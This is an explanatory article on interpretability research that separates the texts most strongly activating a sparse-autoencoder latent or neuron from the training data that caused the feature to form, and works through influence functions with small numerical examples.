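# Examples that most activate a feature and the training data that caused it

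## What activates a feature and what made it form

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a language, a famous person or a kind of formatting. A researcher who has found a feature can collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look at what they share. This is easy and routine. Finding the training data that led the network to represent the property is much harder, and people easily mistake a list of strongly activating texts for that data.

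### How a network comes to have features

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine what it computes. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the model on a piece of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and measures the error as a single number called the loss. It then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The list of these effects is called the gradient, and the procedure is called gradient descent. If the model comes to represent things like formulas or bridges, it does so because that lowered the loss, without anyone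 programming them in.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes one part of such a step. The model holds a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the fit between a row and the model's internal state determines that token's probability. Each step pulls the correct token's row toward the current internal state and pushes every other row away. Training on a soup recipe therefore slightly moves even the row of a token that only mathematicians use. This already makes it harder to trace what the model learned to particular data, since every text has some effect almost everywhere in the model.

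Each layer of the network produces an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A neuron is one position in the list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for explanation, so many researchers look at directions instead. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a feature is present to the extent that the point lies along the feature's direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from this idea and adds the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions.

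To find the directions they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network whose only job is to rewrite the first one's activations. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and the f's say how much of each direction to use. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and f is its activation. Training penalises reconstruction error and also penalises the use of many latents at once, so on any one input nearly all the f's are zero. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

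A latent is the dictionary's version of a feature, but the two don't always match. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE's latents as the one true set of features. One reason is that if two properties always occur together in the dictionary's training texts, the training objective doesn't reward separating them.

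### Two questions about one latent

Suppose a dictionary contains a latent that is active on formulas in LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to typeset papers. Which texts activate it most, and without which texts would it not exist?

Anyone with the model, the dictionary and a large set of texts can find which texts most activate a latent by running each one through the model, recording the latent's activation and sorting the results. The top of the list might be algebra papers full of nested fractions. Those papers may also have made the latent form. But the cause could equally be millions of forum posts that each contain one short formula and don't activate the latent strongly, or partly program code, which shares LaTeX's backslashes and braces. The sorted list can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it is computed from the finished model and includes no information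 about the course of training.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) makes the same point with a picture of a zebra. A heat map can show that an image classifier relied on the stripes, but not whether it learned to detect stripes from zebras or from unrelated patterns in its training set. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) gives a real case involving LaTeX. It traces the training data behind induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". The function of an induction head has nothing to do with mathematics, but text in LaTeX and XML sped up their formation, apparently because such text is full of repetition.

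The top-activating examples also depend on which data the researcher searches. Templeton and colleagues searched The Pile and Common Crawl, two public text collections, rather than Anthropic's internal training set. They note that these collections contain none of the dialogues on which Claude was fine-tuned (given further training for its role as an assistant), so a latent devoted to such dialogues might look like something else. They also tried photographs, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and found that the latents responded to matching images although the dictionary had trained on text alone. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge can thus activate the bridge latent even though it played no part in the dictionary's training. Similarly, a LaTeX paper from last week could top the list for a model that finished training a year ago. Searching the training set itself would exclude such examples,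 but the resulting list still wouldn't be evidence of what caused the feature to form.

### The two training histories of a latent

"The training data" is ambiguous for an SAE latent because it depends on two trained networks. The language model trained on its corpus, and then the SAE trained on the finished model's activations on some collection of text, possibly a different one. Removing LaTeX from the model's corpus could easily have a different effect from removing it from the SAE's texts. If LaTeX were missing only from the SAE's texts, the latent might vanish while the model still represented formulas as before.

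The data used to train an SAE can strongly affect how well it represents a given direction in the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on The Pile and the other on chat conversations. Both have the same number of latents and were trained on 400 million tokens. The report tests how well each can reconstruct a known direction connected with refusing requests. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. An SAE trained on chat data with activations from the base model, the version without chat training, also did better than the SAE trained on The Pile with activations from the chat model. For this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The comparison covers only one small model and one SAE per dataset, so it is unclear how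 far the result generalizes.

SAEs can find latents even in a model that has never been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They then had another language model describe each latent from its activating examples and scored how well the description picked out the right tokens. In many settings the scores came close to those for trained models. This is possible because a random network still assigns each token a consistent vector, so its activations preserve the token's identity. When the researchers broke that consistency, the scores fell nearly to chance. The latents from random networks also tended to be active on one token or a few, and did not grow more complex in later layers as those from trained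 models did. An untrained model might well produce a latent for the single LaTeX command that starts a fraction, but probably not one for formulas in general.

Which latents an SAE learns also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting parameters. They matched the latents one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if the two directions agreed closely. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. So if our LaTeX latent disappears when somebody retrains the dictionary without a certain batch of papers, the missing papers may not be the cause. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that reappear across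 seeds carry most of the useful signal. They also found that the unstable latents reflect small groups of directions that recur across seeds, though each run divides the groups differently.

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model fixed and compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a close match in the reference SAE at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was near the reference level well before that, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well before most of its latents have settled. In one example, a latent in the reference SAE was described as responding to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code, but its nearest counterpart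 at 5 million tokens responded to the word "average" and the statistical expressions around it.

Observation alone rarely separates the effect of the model's training data from that of the dictionary's. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was more likely to have its own latent the more often it occurred in text. Chemical elements that writers mention often almost always had one, and rare elements mostly did not. The model may need many examples to form a feature, or the dictionary may need many examples to learn a latent for it. The two were trained on very similar mixtures of data, so a word that was rare for one was rare for the other, and Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell which frequency mattered.

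### What "caused" can mean

Even as a claim about the model's training history, "LaTeX papers caused the LaTeX latent" could mean several things. The strongest claim is that the latent would not exist without the papers. A weaker one is that it would have formed later. Without the papers, it might also have formed on time but with lower activations on the same formulas, or formed at full strength but responded to other inputs, such as backslashes anywhere, including in program code.

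One of these claims can be true and the other false for the same data. When Chen and colleagues kept the training examples with the highest estimated influence, up to 10% of the total, from updating the model, induction heads formed more slowly but ended up about as strong as in the ordinary run. The examples therefore affected when the heads formed but hardly affected whether they did. An experimenter who had stopped early would have seen a missing head and could have concluded that it needed those examples to form.

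What a feature responds to also shifts during ordinary training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features through pretraining, the long first phase of training, by fitting a single dictionary to several saved stages of the same language model. Some features fade, others emerge, and some change from detecting particular tokens to detecting a whole grammatical class. A LaTeX feature could begin as a backslash detector and broaden later. If different texts started it and broadened it, there is no single answer to what caused the feature.

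A latent's raw activation can be a misleading measure of its strength. Halving the activation and doubling the length of the latent's direction leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, so a latent could look weaker in one dictionary than in another even though it contributes the same amount to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues therefore report the activation multiplied by the direction's length.

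### One example or many

This leaves open how much data to remove. Bacha and George work through a case simple enough to solve exactly. A program has to learn the rule y = x₁ + x₂ by ridge regression, which fits a coefficient to each x and mildly penalises large coefficients. x₂ is zero in every training example but one, so that example carries all the information about x₂. Removing that example makes the coefficient on x₂ drop to zero, so in this case one can say without qualification that the example caused the program to use x₂.

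This breaks down quickly when the informative example is duplicated. Suppose that example has x₂ = 1 and the penalty is 0.1. With m copies, the coefficient on x₂ is m/(m + 0.1), which is 0.909 for one copy and 0.999 for a hundred. Removing one of the hundred lowers the coefficient by about 0.00001, while removing all of them lowers it by 0.999. The hundred individual effects add up to only about a thousandth of the group's effect, so someone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

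Web text contains an enormous number of LaTeX documents, so the LaTeX latent surely resembles the hundred copies more than the lone example. It therefore makes sense to ask, as *GUDA* (2026) does for image generators, how the model would behave if the whole group had been absent from training. But even groups can be replaceable. Chen and colleagues blocked the updates from 95% of the training examples while induction heads were forming, and the heads still developed to some extent. They call the formation of these heads a collective property of the training data.

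Training data attribution methods score training examples by their effect on a trained model. Bacha and George point out that every example had some effect in a loose sense, so the methods aim to measure how much. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) defines the ideal measure as the effect of removing an example from the training set, and adds that calculating this exactly is infeasible because it would require a new training run for each example. Some practical methods, such as influence functions, instead use gradients to estimate the effect of removal. Others, according to quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, add up each example's contribution to lowering the loss during training, fit a simpler stand-in model, or find training examples that the model treats as similar to the case being studied. Researchers can check any of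 these methods with a retraining test on a selected group of examples.

Redundant data also cause trouble for these methods. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document carried a fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When fifty differently worded documents carried the same fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Yu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to averaging scores over a whole document, which dilutes the signal from the few tokens that matter. They recovered much of the lost performance by scoring tokens differently, so the drop reflects the methods' limitations more than how much the documents had taught the model.

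Most attribution work is about explaining a model's output, such as an answer or a label. Chen and colleagues instead explain a measurement of an internal component, which can be a neuron, an SAE latent or an attention head. For the LaTeX latent, one would measure its activation on a chosen set of formulas and score the model's training examples by their estimated effect on that measurement. This calculation would not cover the texts used to train the dictionary.

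## What top-activating examples show about a feature

To find out what an unfamiliar latent responds to, researchers usually start by ranking a corpus by how strongly each text activates it. The corpus can be anything from a hundred thousand sentences to billions of tokens. A text has as many activations as tokens, and a common choice is to keep only the highest:

score of a text = max(f at token 1, f at token 2, …, f at the last token)

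Sorting the corpus by this score puts the top-activating examples first. Someone reads the first ten or twenty, notes which tokens activated the feature most, and writes a label such as "formulas in LaTeX". The label is a guess about what activates the feature in the unread texts, so the last step is to test it on some of them.

The method is older than today's language models. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus collected the image patches that most activated parts of an image classifier. Neuroscientists were classifying brain cells by the stimuli that excite them long before then.

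### Writing and testing a label

A dictionary may have millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. The labels were similar to human-written ones.

Language models also do most of the testing. In a simulation test, a model sees the label and a text and predicts the latent's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In a detection test, the model predicts which texts activate the latent. Heap and colleagues mainly used a third test, called fuzzing, which marks certain tokens in each text with special characters. The latent was active on the marked tokens in only some of the texts, and the model uses the label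 to judge which texts are marked correctly.

Whether a good score is informative depends on the texts in the test. Suppose a latent responds only to LaTeX, but its label is "mathematics". This label would score very well on random web pages, because most contain neither LaTeX nor any other mathematics. It would wrongly predict that the latent activates on arithmetic word problems, but a random sample contains few of those. A bad score is also ambiguous, because either the latent responds to nothing coherent or the labeller described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore proposes tests that measure a latent's interpretability directly, without a label.

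### The same neuron on different corpora

The choice of corpus can change a feature's label completely. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an early language model from Google. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer and treated each position as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

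Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets for neurons and in only 4 of the 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But like neuron 221, the annotated neurons tended to show more than one pattern, with an average of 2.5 across four corpora.

The researchers also ranked sentences by random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. They ranked each sentence by its projection score, which is calculated by multiplying the sentence's numbers by the direction's numbers, position by position, and adding up the results. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 of these sets (82%), about the same as for neurons. A readable top ten is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction in any particular way.

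Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's representations. Sentences with similar content have similar representations, so those farthest along any direction are often close together and share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along a direction come from a different place in each corpus. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they found them.

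Some directions kept the same meaning across corpora, and the researchers found them by looking at the whole range of activations. They sorted each corpus's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It rose steadily in all four corpora for only 0.8% of pairs, and fell steadily in all four for another 0.8%. Such a trend can easily be missed in the top-activating sentences, because ten sentences usually have several things in common and the most obvious one may not be what activates the neuron.

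One precaution is to use a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports top-activating prompts from The Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and the prompts for each neuron studied came from at least two of them. That makes a neuron's label more credible, though if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text, its top examples could still all be of that kind.

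### Predicting what will activate a unit

If the examples show what a unit responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict how the unit will react to a change in the input. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested this with an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, then two copies of another such image, each with a grey or coloured square hiding part of it. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

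Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw no example images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because a square over the main object is easy to reject. Those who saw examples were right 66% to 68% of the time. Photographs helped about as much as synthetic images that the researchers had optimised to activate the unit. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored at most 73% in any condition. The photographs came from the classifier's own training set, so even real training images that strongly activated a unit gave people only a modest idea of what in an image activated it.

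Top-activating examples help people recognise more examples of the same kind, but people who have seen them may know little about the rest of a unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new images belonged with the strong ones. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, and newer, larger models were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier. But the two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's range, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used less extreme images.

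The place in an input where a feature's activation peaks can also mislead. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each one an internal state, but its attention layers pass information between patches, so a latent can be most active on one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives the example of a latent named "Despair", which in one image was most active on a patch of background floor. Tracing the activation back through the network to the input showed that it came mostly from some spilled pills, and the latent was active only when the image also contained a frowning face.

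The researchers checked the tracing by inserting patches into a blank image one at a time. Following the order given by the tracing restored the latent's activation better than starting with the patches where the latent had been most active. Among the first 100 latents in each layer, they found few cases of the problem in the early layers and about 14% at the peak, in layer 22. They made these judgements by hand and describe them as subjective.

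That study covered only images, but attention also moves information between tokens in a language model. If a latent is most active on a full stop, it may be responding to something earlier in the sentence. Replacing words and measuring the activation again would test this.

### Weak activations and effects on the output

Recent work on language models often uses "neuron" to mean a hidden unit in an MLP, a block within each layer, rather than any position in a layer's output. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state. A researcher can therefore describe it both by what activates it and by what it adds.

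*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, shows that a description of what activates a neuron can differ greatly from a description of what the neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written label for what activates the neuron does not mention John. Because the two prompts are on unrelated topics, someone who read only the activating texts might conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions, when it contributes the same token in both cases.

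Sorting from the highest activation down can also miss important texts. This neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so a list that starts with the largest positive values would leave out the texts where it does this.

The right label for a feature can also depend on how far down the list of examples one reads. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Its label could be "the Titanic" or something broader. The essay adds that some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations occur where the next word is "boat", a pattern that a labelling tool will miss if it uses only the preceding text.

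Labels that cover only strong activations can still be useful. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. It also reports that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The top-activating examples, together with the most negative ones for neurons that take negative values, may therefore show most of what matters to the model's predictions, even though they omit most inputs.

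The same researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, which is the easy kind of test discussed above. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. In the high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for a description, because one based on an accidental similarity among the top examples would be unlikely to produce a new maximum.

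### Do most neurons have one main job?

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from the usual view that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. They think methods that produce a label in a single pass struggle to capture several concepts, so they built a system of multiple AI agents to describe neurons.

Cammarata now disputes it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference.

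The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, the Titanic neuron has one job if steam engines count as an offshoot of its main topic, but two if they count as a separate topic. The figure is best read as a rough estimate for strong activations.

Shone and Dunlap's main result is about a different question, how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could contribute only one concept each time and still be active in several unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron is. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations mainly by how it interacts with the rest of the network, and only secondarily by the topics of the texts. They found that most neurons have a single function or one that greatly outweighs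 the others, but that some have several. The three claims are compatible, but they are about different quantities, so they don't confirm the same number.

None of the replies so far has tested the 90%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for the smallest model to about 286,000 for the largest. Nobody could explain a prediction by reading 286,000 labels, even if every label were perfect. The result doesn't show how many jobs each neuron has, but inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of that question.

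testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and would like to see the labels tried on gibberish, jailbreak attempts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is much the same worry as the one about BERT. Ten billion tokens is a far larger sample than a set of Quora questions, and the BERT neurons were positions in a layer's output rather than MLP units, so one shouldn't expect the illusion to be equally bad. But a label that works on ordinary text may fail on text of a kind that the corpus hardly contains, and safety researchers often care most about unusual inputs.

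Top-activating examples can still be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their top-activating passages, their automatic labels and what they add to the output, then used the neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

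### Readable examples without training

The label scores that Heap and colleagues found for randomised Pythia models suggest that a network can have readable top-activating examples even if it has learned nothing. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version the parameters had their real starting values from before training, and in others they were new random numbers matched to the mean and variance of the trained ones. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and do the fuzzing test. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two models tried.

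The examples show how a random model can score well. For one latent from a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, the top three texts were about the Starkville symphony orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. In all three, the latent activated on the token "Stark", at between 77 and 80. The automatic label described people or entities with authority over something. The examples have an obvious pattern only because the SAE has found the token's random vector; the network has learned nothing about orchestras or superheroes.

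A measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to can separate such cases from more interesting ones. Heap and colleagues added up a latent's activation on each distinct token in its top examples and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the total. If all the activation is on "Stark", H is 0. If it is spread evenly over eight tokens, H is 3. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. In the trained model, there were also latents that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activations well. A good label that covers many different words is therefore much better evidence that the model learned something than a good label for a single word.

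Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average label score is not enough to show that SAEs on trained models find more than SAEs on random ones. They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. They tested one family of models and used one main pipeline for writing and scoring labels.

The dictionary can be partly random too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, random numbers set before training determined which inputs would activate each latent most, and training could adjust only the threshold and what the latent added to the reconstruction. In another, training could move each latent's direction but had to keep it at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical directions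 and 0 means perpendicular). The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic label tests, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

The version with movable directions came closest to ordinary SAEs, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a very different direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional internal state typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot. The experiment is better evidence that label scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one than that SAEs learn nothing.

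*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such findings to an episode in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the large number of areas it tested. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation against a specific alternative hypothesis. For a latent, the alternative could be that an untrained network with the same architecture would give an equally readable list.

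If a latent passes that comparison, training contributed to it, but the list still doesn't show which texts were responsible. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Its strongest examples after training could therefore look quite unlike the texts that first shaped it. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, so a fine-tuning example might strongly activate a neuron without having caused its function.

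If the LaTeX latent's top examples in The Pile are all algebra papers, that supports the hypothesis that the latent is highly active on LaTeX formulas in text like The Pile's. A researcher can test further claims about what the latent responds to by ranking examples from a different corpus, reading examples from the middle of the activation range, and checking whether activation falls when the formulas are replaced with the same mathematics in plain words. Finding out whether algebra papers caused the latent to form requires studying the effect of training on them.

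## Calculating how a training example affects a feature

Retraining the model without each document in turn is infeasible, so researchers usually use gradients to estimate a document's effect on a feature. Interpretability researchers also use gradients for a different purpose, which is easy to confuse with this one.

### Two kinds of gradient attribution

A gradient records how a quantity would respond to small changes in something else. In input attribution, the parameters stay fixed and the something else is the input or an internal state. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the basic formula. If y is a score that the model computes and z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations of its latents on the current text, then

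Δy ≈ (∂y/∂z₁)Δz₁ + (∂y/∂z₂)Δz₂ + …

Each term estimates how much one latent contributes to a change in the score. Applying the same idea to tokens instead of latents produces a heat map over the text.

Training data attribution keeps the measured text fixed and varies the parameters. Training on an example changes the parameters, which changes the activation on the measured text, and the method estimates the change in activation. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) makes the same distinction for text classifiers, between heat maps over tokens and a method that traces predictions back to training examples.

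Training data affect the finished model only through its parameters, so only a feature's gradient with respect to the parameters can help explain where the feature came from. When someone says they "computed gradients from the feature", readers need to check what those gradients are with respect to.

### The influence score

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Let f(θ) be the measurement of interest, such as the LaTeX latent's average activation on a set of formulas. Suppose that training has found the θ that minimises the average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

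average loss + ε L(z, θ)

The best parameters shift slightly, by Δθ. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this must hold after the shift as well as before it. The shift changes the gradient of the average loss by HΔθ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z, θ). The two must cancel:

HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

This shift changes the measurement by ∇f(θ)ᵀΔθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

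I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Statisticians developed this idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning. The paper mostly uses the loss on a test example as f, but f can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, including the activation of a neuron or latent.

∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why there is a minus sign. If the model already predicts z almost perfectly, this gradient is close to zero and so is the score. ∇f(θ) is the direction that raises the feature measurement fastest. Without H⁻¹, the score would measure how far training on z moves the parameters in that direction.

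H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as a measure of the other examples' "resistance". If moving the parameters in some direction would greatly increase the loss on those examples, a little extra weight on z can't move the parameters far in that direction.

They showed why this matters with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s harmed the model's ability to recognise a test image of a 7, but when they left out H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so multiplying any two images pixel by pixel makes them appear at least somewhat similar. Leaving out the size of the training error overestimated the influence of many images that the model had already fitted well.

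A positive score means that more weight on z would raise the measurement. Removing z corresponds to setting ε to −1/N, which gives an estimated change of −I(z)/N. Sign conventions differ between papers. Some define influence as the effect of removal, and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* reverses the sign because it measures a loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident. The first step in comparing two published rankings is therefore to check their sign conventions.

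### An example with three training points

In a simple example, a neuron has one parameter w, and its activation on an input x is w·x. We fit w by least squares to three training examples: A (x = 3, target 3), B (x = 1, target 2) and C (x = 1, target 0). The best w is the sum of x times target divided by the sum of x², which is 11/11 = 1. The neuron's activation is therefore 3 on A and 1 on both B and C.

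Let the loss on each example be half the squared error, so that its gradient is (w·x − target)·x. This is 0 for A, −1 for B and +1 for C. H is the average of x², or 11/3. Measure the feature on a probe input with x = 1, so that f is just w and its gradient is 1. The influence score of B is then −1 × (3/11) × (−1) = 3/11. Removing B should change w by −(1/3)(3/11), or about −0.091. Because the example is so small, we can also refit w exactly:

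| Removed | Activation on the removed example | Estimated w | Actual w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.909 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 1.091 | 1.1 |
| A and B | 3 and 1 | 0.909 | 0 |

A activates the neuron three times as strongly as the others, but removing it changes nothing because the neuron already fits it perfectly. B and C produce the same activation but have opposite effects. A list of top-activating examples would rank A first and would not distinguish B from C.

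Removing A and B together changes w from 1 to 0. The influence estimate for this change is only −0.091, because it adds A's score of zero to B's score of −0.091. But A supplies 9 of the 11 units in the sum of x², so it contributes most of H. While A is present, moving w away from 1 raises the loss steeply. With both A and B gone, C alone determines w. Similarly, an algebra paper that the model predicts perfectly could have an influence score of zero for the LaTeX latent and still do much to keep the feature as it is.

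Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, study a correction called the one-step Newton approximation, which recalculates the curvature without the removed examples. In this example, only C is left, so the sum of x² is 1 instead of 11. The estimated change becomes −1 and the new w is 0, which is correct. The correction is exact for squared error, but it takes a lot of computation because each group needs its own inverse matrix.

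### Approximating the curvature of a large model

Nobody can compute H⁻¹ directly for a real model, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. A single weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million parameters, so its part of H alone has about 280 trillion entries.

H may also have no inverse. Large networks usually have many equally good settings of their parameters, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Some directions then have zero or even negative curvature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original formula performs poorly in practice. The usual replacement is the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. For the standard language-model loss, G never has negative curvature. Adding a small positive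 number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction guarantees an inverse:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The I inside the brackets is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, explain that the correction gives less weight to directions in which small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions on reference data. It therefore favours examples that would raise the measured concept without changing much else. If λ is very large, G has almost no effect, and the ranking becomes the one given by plain gradient similarity.

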